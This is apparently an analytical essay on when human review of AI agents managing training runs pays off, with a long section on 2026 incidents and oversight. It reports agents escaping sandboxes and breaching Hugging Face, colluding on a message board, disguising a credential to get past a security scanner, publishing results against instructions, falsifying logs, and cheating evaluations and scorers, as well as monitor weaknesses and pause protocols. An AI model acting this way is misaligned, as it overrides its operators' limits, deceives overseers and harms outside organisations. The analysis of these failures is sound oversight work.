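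OpenAI estimates that agents working alone fail at 65% of training-run launches, counting runs of all sizes. Most of those failures probably waste little time or compute, as when a job never starts. But if even 3% of them were mistakes that wasted ten days of a large run, the agent would make such mistakes in about 2% of launches, which is above the 1.7% threshold.

The price of a GPU, for which estimates vary widely, barely matters either. Dividing everything by $V$ converts dollars into hours of cluster time. The review saves an average of six hours, or 2.5% of 240. It delays the run by two hours and uses staff time whose salary cost equals two minutes of cluster time. If GPUs became three times as expensive, the review would still save six hours and use about two.

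More reviews bring diminishing returns. A second group that caught half of the remaining mistakes would save $900,000. A third would save $450,000, which is less than the $610,000 it costs. Even these estimates are optimistic, because a second group will often miss the same mistakes as the first.

Most of the cost comes from waiting, which a company can often avoid by scheduling the review while another job is still using the cluster. It can also start the run and review it at the same time. If the reviewers find a serious mistake after two hours, the company has wasted two hours instead of ten days. Since they would find one in only 2.5% of launches, the average waste is three minutes per launch, compared with two hours if every launch had to wait. Starting before the review is finished works for a pre-training run that only reads data and updates a model. It is riskier in reinforcement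 learning, where the model may use tools and do something irreversible within the first two hours.

Very small jobs don't justify a human check. A fifteen-minute check by one person costs $125. With the same 5% chance of a mistake and the same catch rate, the check pays for itself only if a mistake would waste at least $5,000 of computing, which a job on eight GPUs would take almost nine days to use. This is a reason to let agents launch their own small experiments, even if they fail fairly often.

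### Faults that can't wait for a person

Human approval wastes a lot of time when a run needs it several times a day. Suppose a run has about 7.8 faults a day, roughly the rate of unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, and each waits half an hour for someone to approve a restart. The cluster is then idle for 3.9 hours a day, or 16% of the run. Over sixty days, it loses 234 hours, or nearly ten days. The company would certainly lose about as much time as the bad launch would have wasted, though the bad launch had only a 5% chance of happening.

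A larger cluster makes this worse. If GPUs failed at the same rate as Meta's did, a job on 100,000 of them would have a fault about once every half hour of training. With a half-hour wait after each fault, the cluster would be idle about half the time.

TensorPool, a start-up that helps companies run training jobs, describes how this problem affects small teams. A job crashes at three in the morning, nobody notices until they wake up, and the team loses more than eight hours of computing. On the 100,000-GPU cluster, eight hours would cost $2.4 million. TensorPool sells an agent that reads the logs, tries to find the cause and restarts the job from its last checkpoint. If the agent can't fix the problem, it sends a person its preliminary diagnosis and a list of what it tried. Customers specify in advance which actions it may take.

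TensorPool has an interest in making the problem sound bad, and it doesn't publish a success rate for its agent. Its experience also comes from much smaller jobs. When it released the agent, customers had used a total of 100,000 GPU-hours on its platform for training across several machines, which the example cluster would use in an hour.

A company with a large cluster could also pay people to watch it around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times would cost $12,000 a day at $500 an hour. If that cut the average wait from thirty minutes to five, it would save 3.25 hours of cluster time a day, worth $975,000, so there is a very good case for a night shift. But the remaining five-minute waits would still cost $195,000 a day, and most restarts don't need a person's judgement.

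The next table applies the rule to four decisions, again with a 5% chance of error and reviewers who catch half the errors. The losses and waiting times are illustrative.

| Decision | Training lost if it is wrong | Wait for a person | Average saving from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same settings after a machine fails | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Go back to a checkpoint and lower the learning rate | 1 day | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
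| Change the training data for the rest of the run | 5 days | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Launch the run | 10 days | 2 hours | 6 hours |

Checking an ordinary restart costs twenty times as much as it saves. Waiting for even a perfect reviewer would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than half of its restarts wrong. Checking a learning rate change is close to break-even, so a company could reasonably let the agent make such repairs without approval in some circumstances and require approval in others. Checks on data changes and launches are clearly worth the wait. People should therefore make the rare decisions that are expensive to reverse and leave frequent, easily undone ones to machines.

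The loss from a mistake depends on how long it stays hidden, so the same kind of decision can rank higher or lower in the table, and a company that finds mistakes sooner can safely delegate more. For example, a benchmark test every 1,000 steps could have exposed Argonne's frozen parameters long before step 17,000, leaving less training to repeat.

Automatic checks take up computing time too. OpenAI decided to monitor all tool use by Astra, a powerful model, and Forkast describes the computing power this requires as a permanent new cost of developing such models. If monitoring used 1% of the computing in a sixty-day run, it would take up more than fourteen hours of cluster time, as much as leaving the cluster idle during seven launch reviews. Monitoring might still be worth it, since it works all night and doesn't hold up the run.

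### Lambert's argument about resources

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects people to keep control of large amounts of computing for a different reason. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI companies have to raise huge sums, earn revenue from their computers and spend heavily on research all at once. With so much at stake, there will always be internal politics over who gets resources and which ideas the company backs. Research leaders, who rank above both the human researchers and the AI systems, make those choices.

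Lambert thinks AI will mostly contribute local optimizations at first, using less than $1 million of resources a day. He doubts that a company would set aside billions of dollars of research computing for models to run experiments from start to finish on their own. He expects this limit to remain as models improve, because companies would still be "organizations where humans are the bottleneck on resources".

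A million dollars a day, though, pays for about 13,900 GPUs running around the clock at $3 per GPU-hour, not far below the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3. An agent could stay within Lambert's figure and still run a training job that would have been among the world's largest a few years ago. Limiting each agent's spending would also do little to limit the total. Twenty agents each spending $350,000 a day would use almost all of the example cluster. To keep agents from controlling most of its computing, a company would need to limit their combined spending.

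OpenAI already rations computing among its own researchers, who must apply to top executives for "credits" to start projects, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by The American Bazaar. Current and former employees said that researchers working outside large language models increasingly had their requests refused or received too little computing to test their ideas. A company that rations computing this tightly is unlikely to give an agent unrestricted use of the whole cluster.

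This supports Lambert's prediction about who will be in charge, but it doesn't show that those people choose well. Some of the rejected projects may have been better than the ones executives approved. Lambert's argument is about how companies work, not whether a check saves more than it costs, so a company could follow his prediction and still waste money by requiring human approval too often. He does say the resource limit "isn't a substantial friction", which suggests he thinks companies can keep it without slowing their research much.

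### What else the cluster could do

The opportunity cost of holding a run is the value of the best other use of the same computers. A waiting cluster is rarely wasted completely, although the calculations so far have assumed it is. It can run other experiments, serve existing models to customers, or train another model if one is ready. The long queue for computing at OpenAI suggests that many researchers would welcome a few thousand GPUs for an afternoon.

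A company could also rent out its spare machines. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers have seen AI start-ups quietly trying to do so. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, adds that one server broker had expected AI companies to rent out their clusters when they weren't training new models. A company probably couldn't find an outside tenant for a two-hour gap, but it might for a pause of several weeks.

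The value of the spare time depends on the GPU rental market. Early in 2026, almost nobody could rent GPUs at short notice. SemiAnalysis found that half of the providers it asked for 64 older GPUs had sold out, and that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon rents out spare capacity. In such a market, a company that wasted ten days of training might be unable to buy replacement time at a reasonable price, and would have to take it from its other projects. World Journal reports that by December prices for multi-year contracts were falling, but several index providers found rental prices fairly stable.

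Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the prices of GPU rentals and tokens, the units in which companies sell their models' output, moved in opposite directions during 2026. An hour of cluster time can therefore become more valuable to rent out while each token it produces for customers sells for less. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on a single figure for $V$.

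#### OpenAI's data from August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened the security rules for Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to figures OpenAI published, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

These percentages also show roughly how large a change this was. Let $A$ be the original allocation to Astra-class models and $B$ the allocation to all others. The increase in the other models' share was 85% of the Astra decline, so

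$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \qquad B \approx 2.9\,A.$$

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the computing that OpenAI analysed. The restrictions freed about 15% of the total, and other work used all but about 2 percentage points of that.

If a held pre-training run could release its computers to other jobs as efficiently, holding it would cost much less than the cluster's rental price. Two hours on the cluster cost $600,000, but other jobs would recover 85% of that, leaving a loss of $90,000. With the reviewers' salaries, the launch review would cost $100,000 instead of $610,000. It would then pay for itself even if the agent made a ten-day mistake in only 0.3% of launches.

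That is a best case because OpenAI measured how many GPUs had work but doesn't report how useful the replacement work was. Researchers presumably gave the GPUs to their most valuable projects first, so the replacement work was probably worth less. If it was worth half as much per hour, it would recover only 42.5% of the value, and a two-hour wait would cost $345,000.

The data also cover reinforcement learning, where many jobs of different sizes run side by side. But a large pre-training run may take up most of a cluster. If it uses 80%, the other jobs would have to grow to more than four times their size to absorb 85% of the computing that a pause frees. At OpenAI they only had to grow by 17%. A company could still do this if it had prepared enough experiments in advance.

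When OpenAI shut down its training container service in July, computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. Many models shared the service, so researchers couldn't keep working by switching models, as they could under the August rules, which applied to one class of model. Holding a single run disrupts little work because researchers can move to other work in the meantime.

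Reassigning computing power also weakens a pause as a safety measure. If a company stops training one risky model and immediately uses the GPUs for another, the pause costs little but may not slow development much. OpenAI makes a similar point and argues that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what happens to the computing power that new controls restrict.

#### The price of a late release

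Other jobs can use a waiting cluster, but they can't recover the revenue lost by delaying the new model. Suppose that model would bring in $20 million a day more than the company's existing one, until a better model replaces it on a fixed date. A two-hour wait then costs an extra $1.7 million in lost revenue, nearly three times the value of the cluster's time.

But a failed launch would also delay the release. Ten lost days would cost $200 million in revenue on top of the $72 million of computing. A review that prevents 2.5% of launches from failing this way saves $6.8 million on average and costs about $2.3 million if the cluster waits. The savings are still about three times the cost, as they were when only the cluster's time was counted. Pressure to release quickly is therefore a good reason to make reviews faster or schedule them earlier, rather than skip them.

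People under pressure may see it differently, because the delay is certain and the failure is only possible. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, quotes a former employee as saying that AI companies "want to have the best model every quarter". A two-hour review takes up less than 0.1% of a ninety-day quarter, while a ten-day failure takes up 11%. But someone trying to meet the deadline on the last afternoon may notice only the two-hour delay.

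Falling behind in pre-training can affect a whole company. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* quotes Altman as telling TIME that OpenAI had made missteps, "specifically on pretraining in research", and had fallen behind where it wanted to be. The company later wound down side projects, including its video app Sora, and moved resources to Codex. Altman didn't say whether the trouble came from failed runs, slow decisions or choosing the wrong research, so this isn't evidence for or against human reviews. It does suggest that $72 million of wasted computing could be a small part of what a serious mistake costs.

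### When the argument fails

The calculations so far have assumed that reviewers never make things worse. In practice they will sometimes reject a plan that was fine. If they do this to a fraction $f$ of the correct plans, and each wrong rejection costs $K$, then

$$W = (1-p)\,f\,K.$$

Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 10% of good launches, and each rejection delays the run by a day, at a cost of $7.2 million. This adds $684,000 to the average cost of a review. With a 5% chance of a ten-day mistake, the review still saves about $500,000 on average, even if the cluster sits idle during the review. If reviewers wrongly rejected 20% of good launches, the review would lose money.

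A more reliable agent would also change the answer. If the agent made a ten-day mistake in only 1% of launches, the same reviewers would save $360,000 on average, but their wrong rejections would cost $713,000. The company would do better without them, even if the review never delayed the cluster.

It is tempting to conclude that people should hand over control as soon as agents make fewer mistakes than reviewers, but the cost of the mistakes matters as much as their number. Ignoring delay and salaries, the review pays as long as

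$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,f\,K.$$

If reviewers catch half of the agent's mistakes and wrongly reject 10% of its good plans, review saves more time than it wastes whenever the agent is wrong more than about 2% of the time. The threshold is this low because a wrong rejection wastes one day and an uncaught mistake wastes ten. Review would therefore be worthwhile even for an agent with a 3% error rate, which would be wrong far less often than its reviewers. A company would want to limit the time lost to wrong rejections, for example by letting the agent answer an objection within the hour.

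A person and an agent together don't always make better decisions than either would alone. METR expects the pair to do at least as well as a person or an agent alone if the person uses the agent efficiently. But it also cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it. A reviewer might talk an agent out of a correct diagnosis, or be persuaded by its confident explanation to ignore a real warning.

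The argument also fails if reviewers approve everything. Their catch rate $c$ is then zero, so the review prevents nothing, but the company still pays for the salaries and any waiting. The review may even do harm, because engineers who believe ten people will look at a plan may test it less carefully.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time, and good reviewers catch half of its mistakes and never reject a correct plan, they will approve 97.5% of its plans. They would have about a 36% chance of approving forty plans in a row, which is the same record careless reviewers would leave.

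A company could tell them apart by planting mistakes in some of the plans without telling the reviewers which ones. In the launch example, a review that makes the cluster wait has to catch at least 17% of mistakes to pay for itself, even if it never rejects a sound plan. If the reviewers missed all of twenty planted mistakes, the company could be 95% confident that their catch rate was below 14%, which is too low for this review to pay for itself. The test doesn't require a large run, so it could be finished within weeks, unlike the agent's own record.

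Salaries also understate the cost of reviewing when only a few people are good at it. Lambert observes that a researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents at once and that some people can manage thirty or forty, but that hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day for them. Good reviewers could be similarly scarce. Suppose an hour of a good reviewer's time is worth $10,000 to the company because of the other research they could be doing. A two-hour launch review by ten of them would then cost $200,000, which is still well worth spending if it prevents an average loss of $1.8 million. A fifteen-minute check by one of them would cost $2,500, and a job would need to put $100,000 of computing at risk, rather than $5,000, to be worth checking.

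## Do agents stay within the authority they are given?

So far, the reason given for reviewing an agent's plans is that it can make honest mistakes, such as choosing a bad learning rate. An agent can also pursue the right goal by means nobody approved. It needs broad access to do useful work on a cluster, so it can usually run many more commands than anyone intends it to. If someone tells it to get a stalled job running again, it might free GPUs by killing a colleague's experiment. The job would then run, and a classifier that checked only whether agents complete their tasks would count this as a success.

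More capable agents can be more likely to exceed their authority, because they may keep trying until they get around a restriction that would have forced a weaker agent to stop and report back.

### An agent doing training research

The incident closest to managing a training run happened while an agent was doing research on training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave this model the version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. The model found a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which led to a significant improvement.

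OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, blocked access to outside sites, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the result. Earlier models had met the same restriction and given up on that step.

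The conflicting instructions are a partial excuse. A new employee might also have wondered which to follow, but would probably have asked. The block on outside access was also a strong hint about what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including the one that Opus 4.7 produced in Prime Intellect's test. Unlike a damaged run, which a company can return to a checkpoint, a research result can't be withdrawn once competitors have read it.

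In another case, the same model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking each action separately is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. It paused access to the model, built a monitor that follows entire sessions, and later restored limited access.

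OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. Some of the missed actions could be much more serious on a training cluster. In one case, several programs had got stuck, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. If the machine had been part of a large training run and the model had permission to kill the training processes, the command could have stopped thousands of GPUs.

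OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, though extra training helped. Forgetting instructions would be a problem over a two-month run.

### Agents in training and under evaluation

The most serious incident of 2026 occurred while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can attack software using one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to its technical report, agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet, and broke into production systems at Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released, also took part.

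Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part.

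Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly ruled out other ways of passing the test, and that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical before joining it. Early accounts were milder. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, which the transcripts do not support. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts do support this, since the agents were trying to pass their test and did not aim to damage Hugging Face.

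OpenAI and the outside investigators also differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. But OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting answers they had worked out on the first night.

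On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays OpenAI's account. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web without live internet access. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer there. It then found a gap in the network controls that let it reach a public chatbot. After a test question, it sent 18 more, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to get further access to the internet.

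Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed at the end of July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 released ran on 15 systems. The models in the Hugging Face attack were also under evaluation.

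None of these agents was in charge of a large training run. The evaluations are also a poor guide to how often such an agent would break its rules, because they asked models to attack software, sometimes without the usual safeguards. They do show what some models will do when the approved way of completing a task fails. The September incident is more relevant to overseeing training runs because it happened inside one, and anyone watching that run would have needed to notice it.

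### Cheating on a metric

Companies often judge agents by a score, and an agent can raise a score without doing the work. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

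The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent tries ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are then beyond the agent's time horizon, exactly at it, or well within it, respectively.

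METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judges from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

An agent told to lower the loss of a training run could cheat in a similar way. Suppose the test text is 80% ordinary prose, on which the model's loss is 2.0, and 20% difficult material, on which it is 4.0. The overall loss is

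$$L = 0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times 4.0 = 2.4.$$

If the agent removes the difficult material, the loss falls to 2.0 and the perplexity from 11.0 to 7.4, even though the model hasn't changed. The agent could do this without trying to deceive anyone, for example by writing a filter to remove badly formatted documents and applying it to the test text as well as the training data. A person reading the graph would see a 17% improvement in loss, far larger than most real improvements.

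The obvious remedy is to keep the test text and the program that calculates the loss where the agent can't change them. This would prevent the trick with the filter, but it wouldn't stop an agent from lowering the loss in ways that weaken abilities the test doesn't measure. The July agents also put most of their effort into fooling or tampering with a scoring system they were not supposed to touch.

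"Finish the run" is an equally risky goal. An agent could pursue it by raising an alarm's threshold, skipping every batch of data that causes trouble, or restarting before anyone examines the fault. The run would finish on time, but the model might be damaged.

A supervisor might not be able to spot the problem from the agent's own log. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some record of a command or its output in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, or about 7%. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, a person supervising a large run would want a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit.

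### How an error can pass into the next model

A mistake in training can become part of the model, and the company may then use that model to help train the next one. In ordinary software, by contrast, a mistake usually stops causing harm once someone fixes it.

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for agents to learn to exceed their authority, because it can reinforce behaviour that developers never meant to reward. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it. Training rewarded the perfect match, which reinforced the copying.

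Impossible tasks are especially harmful here. If nobody can complete a task honestly, the only attempts that earn a reward are those that cheat, so cheating is all that the model can learn from it. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour by $1+g$, so that after $n$ rounds

$$o_n = o_0\,(1+g)^n.$$

If the model cheats on one attempt in 1,000 at first and $g$ is 10%, cheating becomes as common as honest effort after 73 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and cheating has a smaller advantage, or none, on tasks the model can solve honestly. But behaviour too rare for anyone to notice early in a run may be common by the end.

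When OpenAI looked back at the training behind the July incident, it found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to it. In one run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that were out of bounds. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI also states that the research agents involved in July had trained while an earlier message board and a route to the internet were open to them.

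This evidence fits the argument well but doesn't prove that particular rewards caused the attack. It comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific RL runs.

Developers can penalise cheating, but the penalty has to outweigh the reward for the cheating that they miss. Suppose that a successful cheat earns 1, an honest attempt at an impossible task earns 0, and a detected cheat earns $-k$. If the developers detect a fraction $d$ of cheats, cheating earns on average

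$$(1-d) - d\,k,$$

which is negative only when $d > 1/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, they have to catch more than half of all cheats. With a penalty of 9, one in ten is enough.

A large penalty for detected cheating may also favour methods that are harder to detect, because the only cheats that still earn a reward are the ones the detector missed. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, in case it had merely learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, METR welcomes OpenAI's policy of not training on whether a model's written reasoning looks good.

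Even this policy has failed by accident. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post in an online community, reports the company's admission that it had graded models on their visible reasoning during some training. The error affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, though only a relatively small part of each model's training. No agent caused it, but it shows that a mistake in setting up a training run can reach models that customers use.

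A penalty also works only gradually. OpenAI says the reward already correctly penalised what the agent did in the September incident. That would have made the behaviour rarer over many attempts, but only a working network restriction could have prevented this one.

Pre-training doesn't use rewards, so errors can't enter through them, but they can still enter through the code and the data, some of which earlier models may have written. OpenAI says it is improving its filters for synthetic data because such data could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. An agent that chose the data for a large pre-training run could therefore influence its successor.

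Removing a faulty model may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The second model could do this without having learned anything from the first model's training.

### Faulty environments, human error and tireless monitoring

Several of these incidents began with a faulty or confusing environment. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In September, the search tool was returning irrelevant results. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents registered real accounts with outside companies. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks a lack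 of instructions on using the open internet may have contributed.

Better instructions and software seem to help a lot. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it gives customers.

But large runs also have faulty environments. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable as intended. An agent managing a run with 7.8 faults a day, as Llama 3's had, would encounter about 470 in sixty days. If it broke its rules after one fault in 100, it would do so nearly five times per run. If better instructions cut this rate by a factor of 100, it would happen in about one run in twenty. That last estimate assumes that a result from cybersecurity tests carries over to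 training, which nobody has shown.

People made serious errors in these incidents too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the people on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Replacing those people with agents might not have helped, because copies of the same model tend to go wrong in the same way. It is hard to imagine more than 90% of 533 human employees joining an attack within hours of hearing about it. A company that gives many copies of one model control over its runs can't count on one copy to object to what the others are doing.

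The best argument for agents is that they can watch continuously and read far more than people can. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In September, an alert reached a person, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. An agent can monitor a run without any power to change it, so this argument supports using agents as monitors more than it supports letting them make decisions.

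AI monitors can be useful but unreliable, as Wijk and colleagues found in their own investigation. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and messages, and say they could not have done the work in the time available without it. The model made errors that took them a while to catch, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have.

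## Who approves, pauses and stops a run, and can people keep up?

An agent that only monitors a run needs someone else to act on what it finds. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. The decisions it has described since July 2026 mostly concern reinforcement learning, during which models can use tools and cause harm. It has publicly said much less about who would stop a large pre-training run, or on what evidence.

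### The pauses of 2026

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by no longer running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This went further than a pause in training. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart.

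The two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for deployment was part of the same response. OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards on them. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Some training continued in the meantime. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPU time for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

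The September pause, which followed an agent's escape from its internet restrictions, lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying it "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October. (Inference means running a model to produce output.) During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

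Outside evaluators have since given reason to be cautious about such assurances. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

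Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its late-August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In June, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause across several companies would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". An incident triggered OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI alone decided when its repairs were good enough to lift it.

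OpenAI does not say in any of these accounts whether it paused pre-training. A Press Trust of India report from September quotes OpenAI as saying the pause covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, pre-training could have continued, because a model in pre-training uses no tools. OpenAI's list of what it restarted in October fits this reading, since it includes only RL and internal inference.

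It makes some sense to treat the two stages differently, because a model that is only learning to predict text can't attack anyone during the run. But stopping late costs more in pre-training. When OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate case from the training pause, it could keep the base model, which is the product of pre-training and the most expensive part. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further RL. A company that finds a serious fault in the base model itself can only fall back on an earlier checkpoint.

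### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI's August post describes how a person comes to pause an RL run. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alarm was false.

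This default stops the run if nobody understands what has happened, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want to continue. The standard is demanding because a team has to establish within half an hour that a possibly very capable model did nothing wrong. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers.

The August rule depends on people following it. In the September incident, staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the rule allowed for a decision. OpenAI's later guidelines add an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but that would not have helped here because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Acknowledging an alert only shows that someone has seen it, so a stricter version would pause the run automatically unless a reviewer cleared the alert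 and recorded why.

OpenAI has also built a faster way to carry out a stop order. Its "Control Room", described in November, can stop research jobs from producing further model output within 35 seconds of a command. The August targets allow 30 minutes for the system to issue an alert and another 30 for people to decide, so carrying out the order now accounts for very little of the delay.

The Control Room is part of the systems that run models for inference, so it suits RL, in which the model constantly produces new attempts. A pre-training run produces no such output, so somebody would presumably have to cancel the job through the scheduler to stop it. If an agent were managing the run and its output were stopped, the training job would keep running without its manager.

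### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes. The paper defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An older definition from AISI covers "a particular training or deployment context". Including training matters for RL because a model may have been using tools for weeks before anyone considers releasing it.

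In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account, describes the proposed process in detail:

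1. The training team writes the case, which covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
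4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether its claims hold.
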